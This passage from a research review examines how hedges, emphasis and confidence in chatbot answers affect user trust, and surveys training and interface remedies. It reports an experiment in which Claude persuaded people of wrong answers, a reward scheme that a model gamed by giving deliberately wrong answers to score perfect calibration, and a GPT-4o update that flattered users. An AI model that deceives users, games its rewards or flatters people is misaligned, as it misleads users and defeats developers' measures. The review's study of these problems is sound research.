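The word lists also have problems. The eight-word maximizer list omits "definitely", which Claude used repeatedly in the published conversations and which Liu and colleagues mention as an example when they discuss the result. The booster list includes "so", "right" and "well", which have many uses besides emphasis. "Largely" is on both the booster list and the hedge list. "Crucial" isn't on any of the three lists, so the analysis doesn't measure claims of importance.

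In DeepSeek's results, maximizers again predicted agreement, and this time so did Quirk's boosters, which contributed about one point. The first study's null result for boosters may therefore reflect the model or the word list. DeepSeek also used maximizers more often than Claude did but was less persuasive overall, which wouldn't happen if adding maximizers reliably persuaded people.

Liu and colleagues preregistered the comparison between Claude and people, but their analysis of wording was exploratory, and they did not assign the words at random. An experiment that gave people the same argument with and without "absolutely" would be much more informative.

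### Claude's advantage shrinks

Claude's influence faded during the quiz. On the first question, agreement with Claude was about 13 points higher than agreement with human persuaders. The gap narrowed by about one point per question, which would leave it at about four points by the tenth. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 points per question, so its advantage was gone by the end. Agreement with human persuaders didn't change significantly.

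Nearly all of this decline came from wrong arguments. Agreement with Claude's wrong arguments fell by 1.58 points per question, or about 14 points from the first question to the last, while agreement with its right arguments fell by 0.45 points per question, which could be chance. This is encouraging, because people who had come to distrust Claude in general would have rejected more of its right arguments too.

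Liu and colleagues also looked at what happened after a quiz taker saw through a wrong argument, defined as staying at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued for the other one.

| Persuader | Agreement before | Agreement afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 72.6% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek | 67.0% | 57.4% |
| Human | 60.0% | 59.1% (not a significant change) |

Someone who ignored the messages would agree about 50% of the time. Measured from that baseline, Claude's influence fell by roughly half, from 22.6 points to 10.5. People discounted Claude's advice, but it still influenced them about as much as the human persuaders did.

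Some of the drop could come from who was in each group. People who know a lot catch a persuader early, so they contribute more of the later answers, and they are also harder to persuade. But the same should have happened with human persuaders, and agreement with them barely changed, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

What people had learned is less clear. They may have stopped taking a confident tone as a sign of knowledge, or decided that their partner was lying, which was true half the time. They may also have grown tired of its style, since a later Claude model counted about 5.3 repetitive turns of phrase per quiz in Claude's messages and 3.1 in people's. This experiment can't separate these explanations, because the confident tone, the false claims and the repetitive style all came from the same partner.

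Everyone who saw through a wrong argument was already fairly sure of the answer, an advantage many chatbot users lack. A person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may not notice its confident errors, and so never get a reason to discount its confidence.

### When a confident speaker makes a mistake

Research on courtroom witnesses has separated confidence from error more clearly. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*.

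In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a campus theft. The key witness either was absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain. In half of the versions, the witness made a mistake, putting the thief's departure from the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim did. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when neither made the mistake, but less credible when both did. They were as likely to reach a guilty verdict when an uncertain prosecution witness made the mistake as when a confident one didn't.

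In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain witness more credible, even though the errors had nothing to do with the accident.

The likelihood ratio suggests why this is reasonable. A confident mistake shows that the witness says "I'm sure" about false things as well as true ones, so the phrase deserves less weight in the rest of their testimony. A hedged mistake gives no such reason for discounting, because the witness was right to express doubt. In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people use the confidence heuristic by default, assuming for want of other information that a speaker's confidence is a valid sign of being right. When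 people learn how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts, they rely on that instead.

The first experiment had only about 12 students per version, too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, though the second found the same reversal. More importantly, the experimenters made sure that participants noticed the mistake and didn't test whether they would have found it themselves.

### How long the distrust lasts

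An older study, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), followed trust over a longer series of answers. Participants judged 60 answers from what they believed was a question-answering system but was really a program that produced answers and confidence scores according to fixed rules. For each answer, they saw the system's confidence as a percentage, decided whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their decision. They learned immediately whether they had won. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

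One group saw calibrated confidence scores throughout. Another saw ten answers with calibrated scores, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more with calibrated scores. The second group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first. A model of each person's bets before and after the five errors estimated a drop of 1.4 cents.

The researchers then varied the number of confident errors.

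| Confident errors | Change in bets (cents) | Earnings per question afterwards (cents) | Average bet after question 40 (cents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| 1 | −0.5 (not significant) | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| 5 | −1.4 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 9 | −0.9 | 2.9 | 5.8 |

A single error had no clear effect on bets, and errors beyond the fifth did not lower them further. Bets had hardly recovered by the last third of the session, but by then people in the five-error group were judging the answers correctly 90% of the time, close to the 92% in the group that saw no confident errors. They had relearned how to interpret the percentages but had not regained the confidence to bet as much as before. A low bet is also an imperfect sign of distrust, since a participant certain that the AI was wrong would bet the full 10 cents.

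Distrust spread to other subjects but was weaker there. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other kind.

Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the recovery as very slow, which may be partly rational. Suppose a hypothetical user is 90% sure that a system is reliable, with 95% of its confident answers right, and otherwise expects only 60% of them to be right. One confident error is eight times as likely from the unreliable system (0.40 / 0.05), so it cuts the user's belief in reliability from 90% to 53%. A confident right answer is only 1.58 times as likely from the reliable system (0.95 / 0.60), so it takes five right answers to make up for one error, and 23 to make up for five. Under the experiment's rules, participants would have seen only about 12 more right answers with confidence of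 70% or above. Other starting beliefs would change these numbers, but any user who expects confident answers to be right will lose trust faster than they regain it.

Unnecessary doubt also lowered users' earnings. A third group saw five correct answers given with 10% to 40% confidence instead of the confident errors. Their bets fell less, but they earned 4.2 cents per question afterwards, compared with 4.0 cents for the group that saw confident errors and 5.2 cents for the group that saw neither.

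The group that saw no misleading scores gives the most hopeful result. Their "well-behaved" scores weren't strictly calibrated, because every answer with a confidence above 55% was right, so a participant who took the percentages literally would have been too cautious. But participants did about as well as the best simple rule, which was to accept any answer with a confidence of 45% or more and would be right about 91% of the time. People can evidently learn what a particular system's "60%" means if they find out the truth seconds after every answer.

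Chatbot users rarely get that kind of feedback. The experiment also took participants less than seven minutes on average, so its lasting effects were measured over only a few minutes. Because it used percentages instead of words, it can't show whether people would learn as quickly from "definitely" and "perhaps", which models use less consistently than this program used its numbers.

### What users type back

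Conversation logs show how people respond outside the laboratory. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The conversations dated from 2025 or earlier, and people had shared them publicly or agreed to have them collected. The figures below cover the 368,644 pairs in which the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it.

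Phrases that refer to research, experts or reports appeared in 31.9% of the chatbots' answers, but web addresses appeared in 1.33%. Like empty emphasis, "research suggests" makes a claim seem more credible without giving the reader anything to check.

The real gap is probably smaller than 24 to 1. A human coder checked about 20 of the flagged answers and found that only about two-thirds appealed to authority, which would reduce the ratio to about 16 to 1. Nobody measured how many appeals the word patterns missed. Some users may also have seen links that are missing from the records, because the exported ChatGPT and Gemini conversations have no separate field for sources. Even so, appeals to authority and web addresses were almost unrelated, so readers couldn't take an appeal to authority as a sign that the answer gave a source they could check.

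Another language model classified the users' replies as checking (asking "Are you sure?" or "What is your source?"), challenging (saying the answer was wrong or offering a different one), or accepting (carrying on). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

The next table shows how these replies varied with the wording of the answer. A figure of 1.10 under checking means 10% more checks per acceptance when the answer had that feature, after adjusting for topic, answer length, model and stage of the conversation.

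| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Confident wording | 0.96 (not significant) | 1.08 |
| Appeal to authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Uncertain and confident wording are only weakly linked to how users respond. Suppose that users normally accept 71 answers in 100, check 12 and challenge 17. With uncertain wording, checks would rise to about 13. With confident wording, checks would fall to between 11 and 12, and challenges would rise to about 18. If confident wording strongly discouraged people from questioning answers, we would expect fewer challenges.

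The features of an answer generally predicted poorly what the user did next. When Biswas and Lin used them to predict the user's reply, the average AUROC was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions based on the topic, the kind of request and the stage of the conversation were slightly better, at 0.59.

The weak links don't prove that wording has little effect. The wording wasn't randomly assigned, and a chatbot may hedge more on difficult questions, which people might check anyway. It may also sound confident when making mistakes that users recognise, which would produce more challenges even if the tone itself discouraged them. The detectors were also imprecise. In a small check, about 28% of the answers flagged as uncertain weren't uncertain, and errors like these tend to make a real relationship look weaker.

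The pattern also depended on the task. In technical help, users checked answers slightly more (1.08) and challenged them noticeably less (0.86) when the wording was uncertain. Programmers may be more willing to ask a tentative assistant for clarification than to contradict it, but this explanation can't be confirmed from the logs.

### Does one challenge lead to another?

Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to check or challenge a chatbot's answer if they had done so at the previous opportunity. At first sight, this is what we would expect if people learned to distrust a chatbot during a conversation.

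Most of this comes from differences between conversations. Some users question nearly everything and others question nothing, so a user who challenges one answer is more likely to challenge others, even if nobody's attitude changes. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the answers.

When Biswas and Lin compared each conversation only with itself, the estimate fell from 25.5 points to −2.9. That is too low, because the method is biased in short conversations. If a conversation has two exchanges and one is a challenge, for example, the other must be an acceptance, which makes it look as though challenges prevent one another. The estimate was +3.9 points among conversations with at least ten usable exchanges, and +7.6 among those with at least five after a correction for the bias.

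Shuffling the order of the replies within each conversation led to a similar conclusion. Users challenged an answer 24.6 points more often after challenging one than after accepting one. In the shuffled conversations the gap was still 18.3 points, so only about 6 points depended on the order. For checking, about 3 points depended on it. Users may therefore learn something within a conversation, but a second challenge could also mean that the chatbot hadn't fixed the first mistake.

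How easily users can find mistakes may matter more. Of the technical help conversations, 14.0% were highly sceptical, compared with 5.2% of the writing conversations. A user can find out within seconds that code doesn't run, but may never discover that an essay contains a false date. This would fit the experiments, in which people learned to discount an adviser once they knew it was wrong. But technical questions differ from writing tasks in many other ways, and these percentages don't adjust for them.

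### Why silence isn't trust

Logs can't show what users believe. Suppose a chatbot says that applications for a grant close on Friday, and the user replies, "Thanks, now help me write the cover letter." The user may believe the date. They may have doubted it and looked it up on the funder's website, or they may still doubt it but plan to finish early anyway. The reply would count as accepting the claim in all three cases.

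Objecting doesn't prove distrust either. Someone who corrects one figure and asks for a new version may still trust the chatbot in general. Users who have lost all faith in it may just close the window, and the analysis misses them because it leaves out answers that received no reply.

This limits what we can learn about hedges from the logs. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants reported searching the internet more often after a hedged reply, but chat logs would not record those searches. A hedge could therefore lead many users to search the internet while hardly changing what they type in the chat. The logs also follow single conversations, so we can't use them to learn whether a person who has used chatbots for a year takes "definitely" less seriously than a beginner does.

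### The missing experiment on importance

None of these experiments, nor those on confidence and praise, varied importance claims alone. Biswas and Lin's eleven features don't include importance claims, so the logs don't show their effect either. The Wikipedia editors' list of AI phrases shows that some readers notice the habit. But a reader can recognise "pivotal" as typical of a chatbot and still assume that the point it describes matters.

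The experiments on confidence may not apply to claims of importance. People discounted a confident adviser after seeing the adviser make a mistake, but a false claim of importance seldom produces a visible mistake. If a chatbot calls a backup crucial and the drive never fails, the user hasn't learned that the advice was exaggerated. Someone who follows ten "crucial" steps and gets a good result can't tell which ones were unnecessary. Users will therefore learn little from feedback about what is important, and would have to rely on noticing how often the chatbot uses words like "crucial".

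A direct test could use the example of ten points. Participants would get instructions with ten steps, two of which affect the result, but not enough time to complete them all. One group would see no emphasis, one would see "crucial" on three steps, including the two that matter, and one would see it on nine. Two more groups would see the same three or nine marks, each followed by a reason. The steps people chose in the first round would show whether the word alone directs their effort. Repeating the task with new instructions would show how many rounds pass before people who see nine marks choose as if there were none, and whether they then overlook the word when a more careful writer uses it.

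## What reduces the habit, and at what cost?

If users can't easily learn which emphatic words to ignore, developers can change the answers instead. They can change what the model is rewarded for in training, block particular phrases as it generates text, give it instructions about tone, or show the model's uncertainty on the screen. Most remedies with measured results deal with confidence, and far fewer with claims of importance.

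### Rewarding answers that help a reader forecast

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) scores answers by how well a reader can predict the facts after reading them. Suppose a doctor reads a model's case note and then has to say how likely each diagnosis is. If the model writes "I'd put Condition A at about 60%", the doctor can forecast 60%. The paper calls a model linguistically calibrated if the probabilities readers forecast from its text match how often the outcomes occur, so that diagnoses forecast at 60% are correct about 60% of the time.

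The researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. First, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a second model merged them into one, giving each claim a confidence that matched how often it had appeared. Training on the merged paragraphs taught Llama to state its confidence in its claims. The second stage used reinforcement learning. A program simulated the reader by using each new paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related trivia question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer.

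The table shows the average reward in an invented case with two possible answers, A and B.

| Probability of A that the wording conveys | If A is right 60% of the time | If A is right 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | −1.85 | −0.24 |
| 95% | −1.23 | −0.20 |
| 60% | −0.67 | −0.53 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest wording scores best in each column. A model scores poorly if it sounds certain when it is unsure, or noncommittal when it has good information. This matters because hedging every answer would be as uninformative as emphasising every point. Band and colleagues point out that a model can be this uninformative and still have a low expected calibration error (ECE), because it can report its average accuracy for every answer. Their own model used a wide range of confidence levels.

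Readers made better-calibrated forecasts with the calibrated model than with versions trained only to be factual, with similar or better accuracy. This held for human readers on trivia questions and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. The readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the results apply best to users who depend entirely on the answer.

The model also wrote biographies, a task it hadn't trained on. Its paragraph about Rory Byrne, a Formula 1 designer, attached percentages to several claims and expressed uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. He was born in South Africa, so even this hedge would mislead a reader. The paragraph also used the word "certain" for the claim that he had "a profound impact" on Formula 1 cars. The only support it gave was that his designs had helped teams succeed, which is true of any successful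 designer. Nothing in the training discouraged this, because the reward depended on questions with definite answers. The researchers also removed subjective claims before scoring the biographies.

### Training against a simulated listener

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on whether a listener would believe them. Mistral-7B wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model played the listener and accepted or rejected each response according to how confident it sounded. The researchers blanked out the answer in each response to keep the listener from using its own knowledge.

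The researchers gave the top rank to both right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected. Rejected right answers ranked lower, and accepted wrong answers ranked lowest. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, to make the higher-ranked outcomes more likely.

Five people then judged answers to 100 questions in what they were told was a trivia game with a teammate. The table leaves out questions whose answers they knew. (The totals follow from the published counts.)

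| | Original model | After LACIE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones, so their trust was better placed. The sample is small, though, and some of the improvement may have come from the model declining to answer. In the automatic tests, the share of questions that Mistral left unanswered rose from 1% to 25%. If the rate was similar in the test with people, about 20 of the 78 replies contained no answer to accept. But the model tended to decline questions that the original version got wrong, so much of this declining was useful.

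Declining to answer also made the model less informative. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, but its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90. The trained model could also be rude. When asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it answered "December", gave its confidence as 100% and explained, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Training with the listener rewarded the model for sounding sure of right answers, and rudeness is one way to sound sure. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that the model often stresses how easy a question is, which users may find annoying.

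The benefit of modelling a listener also varied. For the chat version of Llama 3 8B, LACIE raised the AUROC of the simulated listener's judgements from 0.59 to 0.72, but training on correctness alone raised it to 0.71. For the 70B chat version, the AUROC was 0.70 with LACIE and only 0.58 with training on correctness alone.

### Scoring a stated percentage

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 leave out the listener and train the model to state a number. One of them, RLCR, comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

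reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore gains by being honest about its confidence and also by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A logarithmic penalty also makes honesty the best policy for any given answer, but it can make a useless answer the best choice. With honest confidence, the average reward becomes

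p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is negative whenever p is below about 0.65. An answer that the model knows to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, scores exactly 0. So a model that is only 50% sure does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer and admitting it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model trained this way on a toy task did exactly that, and ended up with a perfect calibration score and an accuracy of zero. The model trained with the squared penalty reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02. (Band and colleagues could use a logarithm safely because their reward depends on the probability a reader gives to the right answer, which a deliberately wrong answer wouldn't raise.)

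*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) and *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also use reinforcement learning with scores that favour honest confidence, while *ConfTuner* (2025) builds such a score into the loss function. LoVeC trains a model to add a confidence score to every statement in a long answer.

The choice of reward seems to matter a lot. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods for a small Qwen model on seven tasks. Training on example answers produced calibrated confidence, while standard reinforcement learning and DPO made the model overconfident. The paper attributes this to reward optimisation in general. But RLCR also optimises a reward and stayed calibrated on the toy task, which suggests a narrower explanation. The overconfidence may come from rewards that don't depend on the model's confidence, much as tests without penalties for wrong answers encourage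 guessing.

Even an accurate confidence percentage may not help much. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model whose confidence never affects what it writes can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors. *Rewarding Doubt* warns that people may trust a system too much because it gives a number.

Some systems express a numerical confidence estimate in words. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) takes a calibrated confidence estimate, looks up hedges that match it, and has a model rewrite the answer with them. It compares the result with simply asking a model to hedge, which is the right comparison because a model can follow that instruction by adding "perhaps" to everything. But the paper uses language models to estimate how confident each answer sounds, and people may interpret the same hedges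 differently.

### Removing overused phrases

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, worked on repeated phrases directly. To find them, they had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative writing prompts and compared its word frequencies with those in human text:

ratio = frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text

In stories by Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, the name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as common as in human text, "unsettlingly" about 3,800 times, and the phrase "felt a profound sense" about 550 times. A name that people hardly ever use will have an enormous ratio, so the ratio better measures how recognisable a phrase is than how often it annoys a reader. It also doesn't show whether an emphatic word has a reason behind it.

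Their first remedy works while the model is writing. When a banned phrase appears, the program goes back to where the phrase began, lowers the probability of its first token, and lets the model choose again. The new probability is

new = old × 10^(−10s)

where s is the strength of the ban. At s = 0.2, the probability falls to a hundredth of its old value. The word can still appear if nothing else fits. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving and "tapestry" is on the banned list. Its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099, but the next candidate, "mural", has only 0.0005, so "tapestry" stays.

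This method removed every banned phrase at full strength without lowering the quality scores. However, going back so often cut the writing speed by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000, though most users would ban far fewer. Forbidding the first token of each phrase is cruder and does much more harm to quality. If "catatonic" begins with the token "cat", for instance, banning that token also blocks every other word that begins with it. With 8,000 patterns, the quality score fell from 68 to 28 out of 100.

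The second remedy trains the change into the model. Each time the program goes back, it records the rejected token and some acceptable alternatives. A new method called FTPO then trains the model to make the alternatives more likely than the rejected token at that point, and keeps the probabilities of all other tokens close to their original values. The table compares FTPO with DPO on Gemma.

| Version | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety of vocabulary |
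| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO is clearly less damaging than DPO here, but the 2,000-pattern version still lost about three percentage points on a test of general knowledge. It was less effective on Llama 3.3 70B, where a more cautious version of the training removed only 66% of the phrases. The quality scores came from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and AI judges favor some styles over others. Every writing test used fiction, so the effect on advice or explanations is unknown.

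Both remedies replace one wording with another. Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Backups are absolutely ...", with a probability of 0.50 for "crucial" and 0.20 for "important". A ban at s = 0.2 reduces "crucial" to 0.005, so the model will almost certainly write "important". The ban succeeds in suppressing the word, but the sentence still gives the reader no reason to make a backup.

### Instructions about tone

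Developers also write down how they want a model to sound. OpenAI ranked possible answers from best to worst in the first version of its Model Spec, the rules it published for model behaviour in May 2024: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI added a section against sycophancy, which says the assistant should act as a "firm sounding board" for users' ideas. In the system prompt for Claude 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic told the model not to open a reply by calling a question or idea good, great or fascinating. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

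Written rules don't guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy was two months old when the company released the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

Instructions in a prompt have mixed results. Adding one line sharply reduced "not X, but Y" in Boggia's tests, but asking for accuracy made most of the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested generalise more. A line such as "write affirmatively" tells the model what to do, whereas a list of forbidden words may prime it to use them. Paech and colleagues say such lists are of limited use and cite earlier work suggesting that they can backfire. They also cite a study of translation and rewriting in which models evaded bans by changing the spelling slightly or using closely related words.

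No direct test shows whether a chatbot forbidden to write "crucial" gives more reasons or just writes "vital". The continued rise of "crucially" in published abstracts is at most a hint of substitution. Telling the chatbot to explain what could happen if the user ignores each piece of advice would address the lack of reasons directly. But the chatbot could invent a consequence, which would be worse than an empty adjective.

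### Showing doubt on the screen

An interface can display uncertainty without changing the answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of doing this with 192 people in the United States, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants all saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong, and could click the links in an answer or search the web.

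One group saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A third saw individual words highlighted in red, with darker red for words the model had given a lower probability. The fourth saw no uncertainty information. Asterisks mark significant differences from that fourth group.

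| | No display | Whole answer | Relations between claims | Single words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |

Word-level highlighting made people agree with the AI more, by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so they were no more accurate. One possible reason is that a low probability for a word often doesn't reflect doubt about the facts. A model that could equally well write "doctor" or "physician" gives each a probability of about 0.5, so the highlighting marks a harmless choice in red. Some participants found the highlighting a useful guide to what to check, while others called it "visual noise". Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the cues reassured people about the rest of the answer.

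The diagram led people to check outside sources less. With it, they clicked links on 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They seem to have used the diagram as a substitute for checking, although all its scores came from the model they were supposed to check. The size of the drop in link clicks is doubtful, because the paper also gives this group's click rates as 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, and these can't average 31.8%.

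The three displays also differed in more than how much detail they gave. The bar and the diagram used the model's stated confidence, while the highlighting used token probabilities, and a diagram of arguments gives people more to read than a bar does. The researchers reasonably argue that real systems would differ in these ways too, but we can't tell whether the amount of detail or the design changed people's behaviour. With about ten outcomes and three displays, one or two comparisons would be significant by chance.

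None of the displays made people more accurate, whereas first-person hedges did in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues. One reason may be that the scores were uncalibrated and often overconfident, as the researchers acknowledge. But even calibrated scores might not be enough. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores improved people's trust but not their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. If 100 answers are each correctly marked "80%", about 20 are wrong, and a user who can't check them will do best by accepting them all.

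Ibrahim and colleagues, in their paper on overreliance, suggest slowing people down at important moments, for example by requiring an extra click before they act on an answer. This might prompt the checking that the diagram discouraged, but it would delay every user, including those who got a correct answer.

### Would people choose the more careful answer?

Developers may hesitate to use any of these methods if people prefer confident answers, but that preference needn't influence the training. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of the field, reports that researchers who train models to express uncertainty usually build their preference pairs from existing data instead of asking people which answer they like. LACIE, for example, used a list of correct trivia answers. But such lists don't exist for most of what people ask chatbots, such as how to word an apology or whether to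 change jobs.

First-person hedges made Kim's participants more accurate but less willing to use the system, so a developer who relied on users' ratings to decide which model to release would probably reject one that hedged this way.

This conflict may be milder if the model hedges only on doubtful answers. Listeners still accepted 81% of the LACIE model's right answers, compared with 84% of the original model's. If most of a chatbot's answers are right and it can identify the doubtful ones, users will see few hedges. The conflict is worst for a model that can't distinguish them, because it will either hedge constantly or mislead people.

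### Warnings that need force

Reducing emphasis can also go wrong when the emphasis is deserved. Suppose a model would begin a warning against combining sildenafil with nitroglycerin with "Never" 95% of the time and "Avoid" 4% of the time, and a developer has put "never" on a banned list with s = 0.2. The probability of "Never" falls to 0.0095, and the model will now begin with "Avoid" about four times out of five. "Avoid taking these together" makes a dangerous interaction sound minor. A list based on word frequency penalizes "never" in this warning just as it would in an answer about fonts.

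Calibrating confidence doesn't fix this either, since the model could be equally sure that the drug combination is dangerous and that a certain font looks dated. A reward for well-placed emphasis would have to take the consequences into account. LACIE's design could be adapted to do this by giving a simulated reader ten instructions and time to follow only two, and rewarding the model when the reader picks the two that matter most. Marking everything as crucial would then score no better than marking nothing, and forceful warnings would remain effective. This would be difficult to set up because most advice, unlike trivia questions, doesn't come with correct answers, so somebody would first have to establish which steps matter and how much harm follows from skipping them.
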